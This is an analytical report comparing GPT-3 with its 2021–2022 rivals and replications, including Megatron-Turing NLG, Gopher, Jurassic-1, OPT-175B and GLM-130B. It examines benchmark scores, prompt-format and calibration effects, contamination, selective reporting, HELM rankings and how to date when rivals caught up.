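Microsoft and Nvidia's model has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used 2.7 times as much training compute. Their report, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), compares the model's scores with GPT-3's on eight tests, taking GPT-3's from OpenAI's paper. The researchers followed OpenAI's settings for the number of examples in each prompt and did not search for better settings. They also adjusted an open-source testing program to match earlier work more closely.

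The table shows Megatron-Turing NLG's lead in points. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and ANLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| PIQA | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| RACE, high school | 2.44 | 2.52 | 1.14 |
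| Winogrande | 2.81 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| HellaSwag | 1.34 | 2.10 | 3.12 |
| WiC | – | 2.65 | 3.16 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 1.20 | 5.80 | 5.60 |
| BoolQ | 17.70 | 5.81 | 7.33 |

The missing entry is GPT-3's score of zero on WiC. Megatron-Turing NLG leads in every comparison, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally good, although the comparisons are not independent. With several examples, its average lead is 2.9 points, just enough to count as superiority under a two-point margin, but its lead is smaller than two points on four of the eight tests.

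Some of the individual leads are uncertain. AI21's version of PIQA has 1,838 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, the same as Megatron-Turing NLG's few-shot lead. The 17.7-point lead on BoolQ is mostly due to GPT-3's low published score, and would be 2.3 points if measured against AI21's run of GPT-3. The five- or six-point leads on ANLI are more interesting because GPT-3 had scored 34%, barely above guessing, and Megatron-Turing NLG reached almost 40%.

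Tripling the parameters therefore brought a modest improvement, in line with the corrected loss formula. Scores on LAMBADA and PIQA rose by one point or less, although the announcement made the increase in size sound like a new generation.

### Gopher

DeepMind tested Gopher much more widely. On 124 tasks, Rae and colleagues could compare it with published results from earlier language models, including GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. Gopher beat the best earlier result on 100 of them.

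The largest group of tasks came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 academic subjects from law to computer science. With five examples in the prompt, Gopher averaged 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. The test's creators, a third party, had measured GPT-3's score. They estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, while guessing gives 25%. Gopher was ahead in 55 subjects. The exceptions were high school mathematics and abstract algebra, where Gopher scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. It gained most in subjects that depend on knowing facts, such as medicine, history and politics. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach 57.1% by June 2022, half a year after Gopher's paper.

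A collection split into many parts can dominate a count of wins: each MMLU subject counts as one of the 124 tasks, so MMLU supplied 55 of Gopher's 100 wins. Gopher won 45 of the other 67 tasks, which is still two-thirds but lower than its 81% across all tasks.

Gopher did little better than GPT-3 on the common-sense tests that most developers used. Without examples, it scored 79.2% on HellaSwag to GPT-3's 78.9%, and 81.8% on PIQA to GPT-3's 81.0%. Both scored 70.2% on Winogrande. On LAMBADA, Gopher scored 74.5%, 1.7 points below GPT-3's score. Gopher averaged about 0.2 points lower over these four tests, so a developer who had published only them would have reported that the two models were about equal. Rae and colleagues also compared Gopher with their own smaller models, and again found that size helped least in mathematics, logic and common sense.

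The most striking improvement, in reading comprehension, is also the hardest to interpret. Gopher scored 71.6% on RACE's high school questions, compared with 46.8% for GPT-3, and 75.1% on the middle school questions, compared with 58.1%. Hoffmann and colleagues, who tested Chinchilla with the same prompts as Gopher, state that GPT-3's RACE results are not comparable because OpenAI formatted its prompts differently.

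Results from smaller models suggest the format matters a great deal. On the middle school questions, DeepMind's 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 31.8% with DeepMind's prompts, not far above guessing. AI21 imitated OpenAI's format and got 53.2% from Curie, a model of about the same size. Differences in training text could explain some of that 21-point gap, but a format that is so hard for a small model may affect a large one quite differently. Gopher could still be better at reading comprehension, but its gain on RACE depends too much on the prompt to show how much better.

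### Tests in Chinese and Korean

PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Yuan 1.0 had no comparable set of scores. Their developers tested them mainly in Chinese or Korean, and OpenAI had not published GPT-3's results on those tests.

PanGu-α's developers published task scores only for its smaller versions, which they compared with each other and with an earlier Chinese model. Naver's researchers tested the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA on Korean tasks and compared it with smaller versions of itself and with models fine-tuned for those tasks. These comparisons can show improvement over earlier models in the same language, but neither includes GPT-3.

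Wu and colleagues compared the full-sized Yuan 1.0 only with other Chinese models, except on size, compute and training loss. Yuan 1.0 exactly matched the correct answer on 30.6% of WebQA's factual questions, compared with 22.5% for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 and 5.1% for PanGu-α. On CMRC2018, a reading test, ERNIE 3.0 had more exact matches (7.6% against 5.6%), but Yuan 1.0's answers overlapped far more with the correct ones (49.2 out of 100, against 25.6).

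The PanGu-α figures in this comparison are identical to the zero-shot results that its developers had published for the 13-billion-parameter version. Wu and colleagues' table doesn't give that size, so a reader could easily think it compares two models with over 200 billion parameters each. The scores also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. With eight examples, the same version of PanGu-α matched 31.2% of WebQA answers exactly, slightly more than Yuan 1.0 had with none.

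Two Chinese models with scores on the same test may have done different tasks. TNEWS asks a model to assign a news headline to one of 15 topics. PanGu-α's developers cut the options to four per headline to save computing time, and their 13-billion-parameter model got 60.3% right without examples. Yuan 1.0 chose from all 15 topics and got 57.2% right, which is a more impressive result.

Wu and colleagues also asked people to judge whether texts had been written by a person or by Yuan 1.0. They used 24 generated texts, including poems, news articles and dialogues, and received 83 valid questionnaires. The participants were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. OpenAI had reported that people struggled to recognise GPT-3's news articles. Both studies show that the models could write convincingly, but they differed in language, type of text and method, so they can't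 be used to rank the models.

Arguably, none of the three models had shown parity with GPT-3, because that requires a GPT-3 score on the same test. A model could be the best in China in 2021 without matching GPT-3, since the earlier Chinese models were much smaller.

On the other reading, the three models led on the tasks that mattered to their users, since a shop in Seoul or a newspaper in Beijing does not need a model that scores well on English exams. GPT-3 was probably weak in languages such as Korean and Chinese, because it had learned mostly from English text. Its translation scores, which Brown and colleagues calculated from the overlap with human translations, are indirect evidence. From Romanian into English it scored 39.5, almost level with the best specialised system at 39.9. From English into Romanian it scored 21.0, while the best system had 38.5, which suggests that GPT-3 could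 understand a language other than English much better than it could write it.

The second reading may well be correct, but the developers did not test it. They could have done so by giving GPT-3 just a few hundred questions in Chinese or Korean, as AI21 did in English. The second reading is the relevant one for the spread of useful products, because a model that beats GPT-3 in a language OpenAI largely neglected may be the better product for a Korean customer. But its developer could have built it without being able to match GPT-3 where GPT-3 was strong, so the Chinese and Korean scores are weak evidence that a developer had acquired OpenAI's level of skill.

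### Prompt wording

Small changes to a prompt can move a score by as much as the gap between two models. Lieber and colleagues gave Jurassic-1 Jumbo the same questions in six formats that differed only in details, such as "Question:" or "Q:" and one line break or two. Its score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 47.5% to 49.7%. That 2.2-point range is slightly larger than GPT-3's 2.1-point lead on the test in AI21's main comparison. On RACE the range was about one point.

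Lieber and colleagues say that OpenAI's paper showed only some of its prompts in figures, and that they had to reconstruct the rest from those examples. They suggest that differences in format may be why their scores for GPT-3 don't quite match OpenAI's. The 15-point difference on BoolQ could have the same cause.

The prompt format can also change the task. A LAMBADA passage often has several sensible continuations, and nothing in it shows that the answer must be exactly one word. OpenAI therefore presented the examples as sentences with a blank to fill. GPT-3 needed several examples to recognise the pattern, which explains why its score fell with one and rose with several. A rival model given several ordinary passages, without blanks, would have done a harder task that was also called LAMBADA.

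### Calibration

Models often give some answers a higher probability whatever the question is, perhaps because those words were common in the training text. Calibration corrects for this by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability when the input is empty. Suppose a model judging a product review gives 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative", but gives 0.8 and 0.2 when there is no review. Without calibration it answers "positive". With calibration the values are 0.7/0.8 = 0.88 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so it answers "negative", because the review raised the probability of that answer.

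Wu and colleagues applied this method to Yuan 1.0 and also expanded each answer label into five synonyms, so that the result would depend less on any one word. They reported the following scores.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 54.3 | 86.9 |
| News headlines, 15 topics | 53.3 | 57.2 |
| Scientific papers, 67 subjects | 38.0 | 48.0 |

On the product reviews, the same model's accuracy rose from little better than chance to almost 87% without further training. The knowledge was already in the network, but the usual way of reading out its answers had hidden it. If only one of two models is calibrated, the difference in testing method could therefore look like a difference in ability many times larger than Megatron-Turing NLG's typical lead over GPT-3.

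GPT-3's own scores on ARC, RACE and one other test include a similar correction. Brown and colleagues divided the probability of each answer by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, after finding that this raised scores on the development questions. Microsoft and Nvidia's researchers copied the method for RACE and also found that it helped. Matching GPT-3's conditions makes the comparison fairer, but developers have to read the details of OpenAI's procedure closely to do it.

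### Test questions in the training text

Developers collect training text from the web, which also contains many test questions and their sources. OpenAI tried to remove the overlap before training GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead looked for test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. They compared GPT-3's score on the full test with its score on the questions without a match.

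For most tests the difference was negligible. On PIQA the check flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were just easier. They could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. They also found 132 puzzles from the original Winograd set, a smaller predecessor of Winogrande, in the training text, and GPT-3 scored 2.6 points lower on the unflagged puzzles. LAMBADA also overlapped substantially with the training text, but removing the overlap changed the score by less than half a point.

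Microsoft and Nvidia's researchers searched their training documents for test material and removed each match, along with 200 characters on either side. If leaked questions raised some of GPT-3's scores, the comparison is slightly unfair to Megatron-Turing NLG, whose true lead on PIQA could be larger than 0.9 points. DeepMind removed documents that resembled the questions of older tests, but Rae and colleagues warn that some questions may still have leaked into Gopher's training text. That warning matters most for MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, though leaked questions would have to cover dozens of subjects to account for Gopher's lead.

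### Selective reporting

Developers decide which results to publish and how to describe them. Lieber and colleagues write that their models perform on par with GPT-3's or better "in all cases", but in their table GPT-3 scores higher than Jurassic-1 Jumbo on five of ten tests, by up to 2.4 points. Their summary also says that Jurassic-1 can be superior in few-shot tests, but the evidence comes from the smaller model and from two tasks chosen because they need many examples. This is a mild case, because the paper includes the full table.

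Yuan 1.0's most prominent successes also came from smaller models. Wu and colleagues reported first place on the public leaderboards of ZeroCLUE and FewCLUE, two collections of Chinese tests, with 13-billion-parameter models, one of which had been fine-tuned. The paper shows the full-sized model's zero-shot and few-shot results on ZeroCLUE in a graph. When the model had to sort app descriptions into 118 categories, adding examples reduced its score almost to chance, because a short prompt couldn't include an example of every category.

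The eight tests reported for Megatron-Turing NLG cover five types of task, and OpenAI had published GPT-3's scores on all eight. They leave out arithmetic and trivia, where GPT-3's results had depended strongly on model size. It is unknown whether Megatron-Turing NLG, the larger model, would have gained more there, so the choice of tests may have hidden strengths as well as weaknesses.

### Which models had evidence of parity

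Each of these faults can shift a score by two or three points, and prompts and calibration sometimes shift it by far more. A model with a small lead over GPT-3 in its developer's own report may therefore be only equal to GPT-3, or even slightly worse. The verdicts below allow for this.

| Model | Comparison with GPT-3 | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (200 billion) | No task scores | Neither |
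| HyperCLOVA (204 billion) | No task scores at this size | Neither |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Ten English tests without examples | Parity |
| Yuan 1.0 | Size, compute and training loss only | Neither |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Eight English tests | Slight superiority |
| Gopher | Many English tests | Clear superiority in academic knowledge, parity in common sense |
| GLaM | Average over 29 tasks | Superiority |

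Among the dense models, Gopher has the strongest claim to have caught up with GPT-3. It scored 16 points higher on MMLU and led in almost every subject, both models were given five examples, and DeepMind did not produce GPT-3's score. The evidence that Jurassic-1 matched GPT-3 is also fairly strong, but it covers only short English tests given without examples, and the main novelty of OpenAI's paper was GPT-3's ability to do tasks from a few examples.

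PanGu-α passed GPT-3 in parameter count in April 2021. AI21's white paper on Jurassic-1 was the first published evidence that a rival had matched GPT-3's scores. It came out no earlier than the model's launch that August, 15 months after GPT-3's paper. Microsoft and Nvidia gave only tentative scores when they announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October, so the first detailed reports of a model that beat GPT-3 came in December, with the papers on Gopher and GLaM.

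## Replications and tests under shared conditions

The rivals of 2021 differed from GPT-3 in design, training text or language, and their developers chose the tests. A replication removes many of these differences. It is the strictest standard for catching up, because a developer that builds a different model can avoid the parts of GPT-3 it could not have reproduced.

Rethink Priorities knew of only two projects that openly aimed to replicate GPT-3. Meta AI finished one of them, OPT-175B, in 2022. The other, by the research collective EleutherAI, ended with a model of 20 billion parameters.

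### OPT-175B as a copy

Zhang and colleagues described replicating GPT-3 as their primary goal for OPT-175B, and gave this as their reason for not adding safeguards against offensive output. The model has GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, takes up to 2,048 tokens at once and uses the same tokenizer. Its training compute was also about the same.

OPT-175B is not an exact copy of GPT-3. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so Meta AI's team assembled its own from books, news, web pages and a large collection of Reddit conversations. They also used a simpler mathematical function inside each layer (ReLU instead of GPT-3's GELU). Under Rethink Priorities' definition, a replication must have an "identical architecture", and OPT-175B meets that requirement only if small changes like this one don't count.

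Replicating GPT-3 cost much less than developing it. Rethink Priorities estimates that the replication's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, and that the core team had 11 people instead of 25. Most of the saving came from newer chips.

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks using OpenAI's prompts, so the comparison avoids many of the differences in wording found in the developers' 2021 reports. They took most of GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper. With no examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of the tasks. It did worse on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on MultiRC, a reading test. On three others, the scores of both model families rose and fell erratically with size, which the team attributed to small numbers of questions.

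Zhang and colleagues left two problematic tasks out of their averages. On WiC, the test of word meanings, OPT always scored higher than GPT-3, but the researchers thought GPT-3's published scores were questionable. On MultiRC, they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and could not reproduce the published result. Some of OPT-175B's shortfall on that test may therefore come from a difference in procedure that nobody outside OpenAI could see.

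Cottier put OPT-175B's average about 2% below GPT-3's on the remaining 14 tasks. Zhang and colleagues called the two models "comparable". For the tests with examples in the prompt, they describe the averages as similar in the text but write in the graph's caption that OPT lags behind GPT-3.

OPT-175B and GPT-3 also behaved differently despite their similar average scores. Zhang and colleagues asked both models whether statements were racist or sexist and scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed cases and false alarms. With no examples, OPT-175B got 0.667 and GPT-3 got 0.628. With several examples and a yes-or-no answer, OPT-175B got 0.759 and GPT-3 got 0.354. OPT-175B was also more likely to write offensive text itself. The team suspected that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in OPT-175B's training data explained both results, although filters in OpenAI's API might have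 affected GPT-3's answers.

### Success or failure

Cottier's verdict that OPT-175B replicated GPT-3 after 23 months depends on his 2% margin, which the model only just meets.

Jingfeng Yang reached the opposite verdict in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023). He defined failure as not matching the performance in OpenAI's paper with a model of similar or greater size. By that standard, he called OPT-175B and BLOOM failures "to some extent". The only successes he named were GPT-3 itself and PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, neither of which the public could download.

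Cottier and Yang agree that OPT-175B scored slightly lower than GPT-3. Cottier thinks a developer that gets so close has shown it can build such a model. Yang's definition doesn't allow for even a small shortfall. He also asks for more tests, because he doubts that the claimed parity would hold over the wider range of tasks on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3.

Cottier acknowledges a weakness in his 2% margin. He chose it partly by intuition about how much a 2% difference would affect a model's usefulness, and partly because Zhang and colleagues had called their model comparable, so the margin depends in part on the claim it is meant to check.

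The result is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Suppose the shortfall is exactly 2 points on each of 14 tests on average, or 28 points in total. If OPT-175B were 10 points behind on MultiRC, restoring that test would raise the average shortfall to

(28 + 10) / 15 = 2.5 points,

and the replication would fail. If it were also 10 points ahead on WiC, restoring both tests would give

(28 + 10 − 10) / 16 = 1.75 points,

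and it would pass. The 10-point gaps are invented, but individual questions matter too. One of the 14 tests, CB, has only 56 questions. Four more wrong answers there would lower the score on that test by 7 points and the average by half a point.

The table below shows how the date changes with the margin. It counts calendar months from May 2020, so Cottier's 23 completed months appear as 24. The last row drops the requirement that the developer had to be trying to copy GPT-3.

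| Requirement | First model to qualify | Months after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate copy, margin below 2% | None by September 2022 | More than 28 |
| Deliberate copy, margin of 2% | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 |
| Deliberate copy, margin wide enough for a much weaker model | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 21 |
| Any design, equal average in the developer's own tests | Jurassic-1 Jumbo, August 2021 | 15 |

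Cottier's survey of models ended in September 2022. If Yang is right, no public model had fully matched GPT-3 by February 2023, 33 months after GPT-3 appeared.

A looser margin would make the date at most three months earlier, because the only earlier attempt was EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. Including that model would take a generous margin, judging by OpenAI's own 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 6 points below the full GPT-3 on SuperGLUE and 14 points below it on TriviaQA. GPT-NeoX-20B would also fail the requirement of an identical architecture, whatever the margin. Even a slightly tighter margin would exclude the only replication and leave no date. The 23-month figure therefore depends on a single borderline case, and a study that quotes it should also give the margin.

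### Why the copies might have fallen short

Yang suggests several causes, and some fit the evidence better than others. OpenAI trained a program to recognise high-quality web pages and filtered out the rest. According to Yang, neither Meta AI nor BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, did this. Zhang and colleagues had removed near-identical documents from their text, but they found that the Pile, a public collection and one of their main sources, was particularly full of duplicates. BLOOM's training text contained many academic datasets and, in Yang's view, too little of the variety of the open web.

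He also blames unstable training. Meta AI's engineers repeatedly changed settings during the run, at one point switching to a different method of adjusting the parameters and then back. They stored numbers in a 16-bit format, float16, which covers a narrower range than the newer bfloat16 and can overflow when values suddenly grow. But by Yang's account, float16 was the only 16-bit choice on Nvidia's V100 chips, which OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The format may have made OPT-175B harder to train, but it can't by itself explain why GPT-3 turned out better.

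The amount of training is also a poor explanation, because OPT-175B and BLOOM were trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3, or more. But GPT-3's training text came from a larger collection, so less of it was repeated.

The differences in data seem the most plausible cause, but OPT-175B and BLOOM each differ from GPT-3 in many ways at once. To separate the causes, someone would have to retrain a model of this size repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. Yang estimates that a single run would take two months on roughly 1,000 of the best chips then available.

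### EleutherAI's attempt

EleutherAI had no parent company. Sid Black, who did the most work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that replicating GPT-3 had been the group's founding goal. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied the computing, and the group spent almost no money of its own. Training of GPT-NeoX-20B ended on 25 January 2022, and EleutherAI announced the model in February.

Cottier gives two estimates of its training compute, 5.0 × 10^22 and 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 16% and 30% of GPT-3's. He judged the model significantly worse than GPT-3 and classed the project as an unsuccessful replication.

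A participant has replied that EleutherAI chose not to go further. If so, the size of GPT-NeoX-20B is a poor guide to the largest model the group could have built. But Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the group was "quite compute-constrained" and could not use as much compute on preliminary tests as on the final run. She added that its members had already trained several models of up to 6 billion parameters and "largely knew what we were doing". The project is therefore stronger evidence of a shortage of computing power outside large companies than of a shortage of knowledge.

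### BLOOM and GLM-130B

Yang judges BLOOM as a reproduction of GPT-3, but Cottier does not list it among the explicit attempts. Because BLOOM is multilingual, a low score in English may reflect the developers' aims as much as their skill.

Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI developed GLM-130B, a model that handles English and Chinese. They reported that it beat GPT-3 by about 1 point on MMLU, a collection of academic exams, with five examples in the prompt. They also reported that with no examples in the prompt, it led by 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests supplying a passage's last word, and by about 9 on a small selection of BIG-bench tasks.

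These leads are weaker evidence than they look. A 1-point lead on MMLU is about parity. A 4-point lead over GPT-3's LAMBADA score without examples puts GLM-130B at about 80%, well below the 86.4% that GPT-3 reached with several examples. Cottier thought the developers had probably picked favourable tests to some extent, but after about two hours of looking into it, he still guessed that GLM-130B was better than GPT-3 overall. Yang included GLM-130B's results among the claims he found questionable over a wider range of tasks.

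### One examination for thirty models

By late 2022, outsiders could use several of these models, and researchers at Stanford University gave 30 models the same tests using a system called HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). They found that developers and later researchers had previously tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 main sets of tasks, and that some pairs of well-known models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

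The 16 sets, which Liang and colleagues call core scenarios, are all in English. They cover tasks such as answering questions, summarising news, ranking search results and detecting offensive comments. Every model received the same prompt, normally with five solved examples. The researchers used the same examples for every question in a run, then repeated the run twice with different examples to see how much the scores changed. They used at most 1,000 questions from each scenario.

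The models included the original GPT-3, which OpenAI's API offered as davinci, along with Jurassic-1 Jumbo, Megatron-Turing NLG, OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and GLM-130B. Microsoft and Nvidia had not released Megatron-Turing NLG but gave the researchers access to it. The researchers could not get access to Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM, so they left them out. The claim that Gopher had passed GPT-3 therefore still rested on DeepMind's own tests.

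To rank the models, Liang and colleagues compared each one with every other on every scenario. A model's win rate is

W = comparisons won / comparisons made.

With 30 models and 16 scenarios, a model with no missing scores is in 29 × 16 = 464 comparisons. A win rate of 0.5 means the model is as likely to win as to lose against a random opponent on a random scenario.

HELM's win rates measure how often a model outscores the others, while Cottier uses average differences. A lead of a tenth of a point counts as a win, just as a lead of 20 points does, so two models with different win rates might still be within 2% of each other. The rate also depends on the other models in the comparison, many of which were far smaller than GPT-3.

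### What the rankings changed

The most accurate model was text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which won more than 90% of its comparisons. Megatron-Turing NLG came second and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic third.

Ten models had win rates clearly above one half, and all those of known size had at least 50 billion parameters. The only model that large outside the group was from the Russian company Yandex, so the ten include the original GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B and Jurassic-1 Jumbo. Liang and colleagues placed BLOOM and Jurassic-1 at the bottom of the ten, which implies that GPT-3 did better than both.

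| Model | Developer's claim or aim | Accuracy in HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Better than GPT-3 | Second of 30 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Equal to GPT-3 or better | Bottom of the leading ten |
| OPT-175B | Comparable to GPT-3 | Leading ten, and the best of the downloadable models |
| GLM-130B | Better than GPT-3 on three tests | Leading ten, below OPT-175B |
| BLOOM | A model for 46 languages | Bottom of the leading ten |

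The results support Microsoft and Nvidia's claim and add the trivia scores missing from their report. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 38.5% answering from memory. Only text-davinci-002 scored higher, at 38.9%, while Anthropic's much smaller model scored 28.7%. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that size especially helps models store facts.

Jurassic-1 did worse on HELM than AI21 Labs' tests had suggested. AI21 had reported that it matched GPT-3's average score with no examples in the prompt, while HELM normally gave five, so the two results could both be correct. Jurassic-1 may have been as good as GPT-3 at answering without examples but worse at learning from them. On film reviews, the largest Jurassic-1 model scored a few points below the two smaller ones, which is odd because larger models in a family usually do better. AI21's results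 support a claim of parity only under the conditions it tested.

HELM's results are more favourable to OPT-175B than Yang's verdict. On XSum, a test of summarising news articles, OPT-175B scored 15.6 for overlap with the reference summaries, while every other model except Megatron-Turing NLG scored below 14. On a set of artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary language, it scored 29.4%, second only to text-davinci-002 among text models. It beat the original GPT-3 on both tests. At detecting offensive comments, OPT-175B scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing, but GPT-3 scored only 53.2%. These results suggest that the two models were in the same general class and had different strengths, but they don't show whether the average gap was above or below 2%.

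GLM-130B ranked below OPT-175B, which counts against a broad claim that GLM-130B had passed GPT-3, although its 95.5% accuracy on film reviews was the highest of all 30 models. Its rank depends on fewer tests because the researchers could not run it on scenarios that require a model's probabilities, including HellaSwag.

HELM provides another estimate of when a rival overtook GPT-3. Liang and colleagues plotted the best accuracy so far against the models' release dates. GPT-3 set a high starting level in 2020, and where accuracy rose afterwards, the rise often came with Anthropic's model in December 2021, about 18 months later. DeepMind's Gopher paper and Google's GLaM paper came out the same month. The graph leaves out models the researchers could not test, so it may date the first improvement too late.

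### Equal prompts and fair prompts

Giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison, because different prompts suit different models. On HellaSwag, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when the researchers presented each possible ending separately and compared its probabilities. When they listed all the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

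The format can also decide which of two models looks better. OpenBookQA is a set of science questions.

| Format on OpenBookQA | OPT-175B | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored separately, with calibration | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Answers scored separately | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| Answers listed together | 30.9 | 69.6 |

OPT-175B leads Anthropic's model by 3 points in one format and trails it by 39 in another. If each model uses its best format, Anthropic's leads by 11. Liang and colleagues concluded that it was unclear in what sense giving every model the same prompt is fair.

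Even the original GPT-3's scores varied between runs. On a version of NaturalQuestions that supplies a passage containing the answer, it scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 with three different sets of examples. Scores on this test were unusually variable, but GPT-3 was also one of only four models whose typical spread between the best and worst runs was 3 points or more. A 2% margin is therefore narrower than the variation GPT-3 often shows on a single test. Averaging over 14 tests cancels some of that variation, so Cottier's rule is more defensible for an average than for each test.

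HELM measured the models' loss per byte on identical passages, a comparison that developers had not been able to make. GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM were among the best at predicting the text, ahead of models that easily beat them on the core scenarios. EleutherAI and Meta AI had trained their models on text from the Pile, which was part of the comparison, and this probably gave them an advantage there. Loss on the Pile was a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models from different developers.

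### The GPT-3 that people used

By 2022, many people used "GPT-3" to mean a different model from the one in the May 2020 paper. OpenAI had added versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, often guided by people's ratings. Users could ask these versions for something directly instead of writing a prompt that the model would continue in the right way.

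OPT-175B had no such training. Zhang and colleagues found that it responded poorly to direct instructions and questions, and that it tended to write a conversation beginning with an instruction instead of carrying it out. They suggested that OpenAI's method might fix this. A member of the public who tried both systems would have thought OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3, even if it had equalled the 2020 model on every test.

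HELM found that OpenAI's newer product, text-davinci-002, was the most accurate model on all nine question-answering scenarios. Its lead on HellaSwag was less than half a point, but on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it scored 62.0% and the next model about 36%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 35.0%, behind only another OpenAI model, which was trained on computer code. No other developer's model scored above 16%.

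Instruction tuning may not account for the whole lead. OpenAI had disclosed little about how it made text-davinci-002, and Liang and colleagues listed its size as unknown. Yang notes that later versions of GPT-3 had also been trained on code. He judges OPT-IML and BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned versions of OPT and BLOOM, to be much worse than OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. This suggests that OpenAI had better underlying models, better tuning or both.

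This evidence bears on OpenAI's lead in 2022 but only weakly on whether others had replicated the 2020 model. Yang does not always distinguish the two. He defines failure to replicate by the scores in OpenAI's original paper, yet he says that "GPT-3" in the essay mainly means the most recent versions, and he cites users' experience with them. If the milestone is the performance of text-davinci-002, the time taken to catch up must be measured from when OpenAI reached that performance, not from May 2020.

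Judging OPT-175B against the newer product could therefore be described as changing the standard after the fact. Cottier had defined GPT-3 as the original 175-billion-parameter model, except where he discussed use of the API. In January 2023, he added a note in reply to criticism, accepting that, given what was known by then, OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely to be significantly less capable overall than GPT-3. He kept the 23-month figure as his best guess at the time of writing and said he lacked the time to revise the study.

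## Choosing a measure of how fast capabilities spread

GPT-3's rivals caught up in a different order on each measure. The table gives seven developers' lags in calendar months, counted from the publication of GPT-3's paper in May 2020. The last column instead counts from June 2020, when OpenAI's first outside users got access. Each lag ends in the month when the rival's model became public or usable, even if the evidence about it came later. "Not shown" means evidence about the full-size model is missing.

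| Developer and model | Announcement and parameter count | Training compute | Scores in the developer's tests | Scores in HELM | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, PanGu-α | 11 | 11 or never | not shown | not shown | none |
| Naver, HyperCLOVA | 12 | not shown | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 15 | 15 | 15 | below GPT-3 | 14 |
| Inspur, Yuan 1.0 | 16 | fell short | not shown | not shown | date uncertain |
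| Microsoft and Nvidia, Megatron-Turing NLG | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | date uncertain |
| DeepMind, Gopher | 19 | 19 | 19 | not shown | none |
| Meta AI, OPT-175B | 24 | 24 | 24, within 2% | unclear | 23 |

All seven models had at least as many parameters as GPT-3, so measuring by parameter count gives the same lags as measuring by announcement date. Huawei and Naver have the shortest lags on that measure, but they are missing from the score columns because neither published task scores for its largest model. On training compute, Huawei is first if its PanGu-α model processed 409 billion tokens, but AI21 Labs is first if PanGu-α processed 40 billion. In HELM, Stanford's set of shared tests, only Microsoft and Nvidia's model ranked clearly above GPT-3, though four other developers had announced their models earlier.

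Training dates change the order again. DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3, and Meta AI finished OPT-175B after 27 months. Huawei and its partners must have finished PanGu-α after 15 to 18 months, since its training text includes web pages from December 2020 and their report came out in April 2021. DeepMind is sixth of seven by announcement but ahead of both Huawei and Meta AI by training date. Depending on the measure, the first developer to catch up was Huawei, AI21 Labs, Microsoft with Nvidia, or DeepMind.

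### Who could build such a model

Training compute, together with proof that the run finished, is the best evidence that a developer could build a model like GPT-3. Compute was the largest expense. Rethink Priorities estimates that the average project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81), and that collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost only about $660,000. It ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle and engineering expertise as the second biggest. A developer that finishes a run at this scale has overcome both. Parameter count is weaker evidence because it can describe a network that nobody has trained.

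The proof can be a falling training loss, a set of test scores or a working service. AI21 Labs, Microsoft and Nvidia, DeepMind and Meta AI all meet this standard. Inspur arguably does too. Its Yuan 1.0 used 16% less compute than GPT-3, but a company that could train such a model on 2,128 chips could probably have trained it a little longer.

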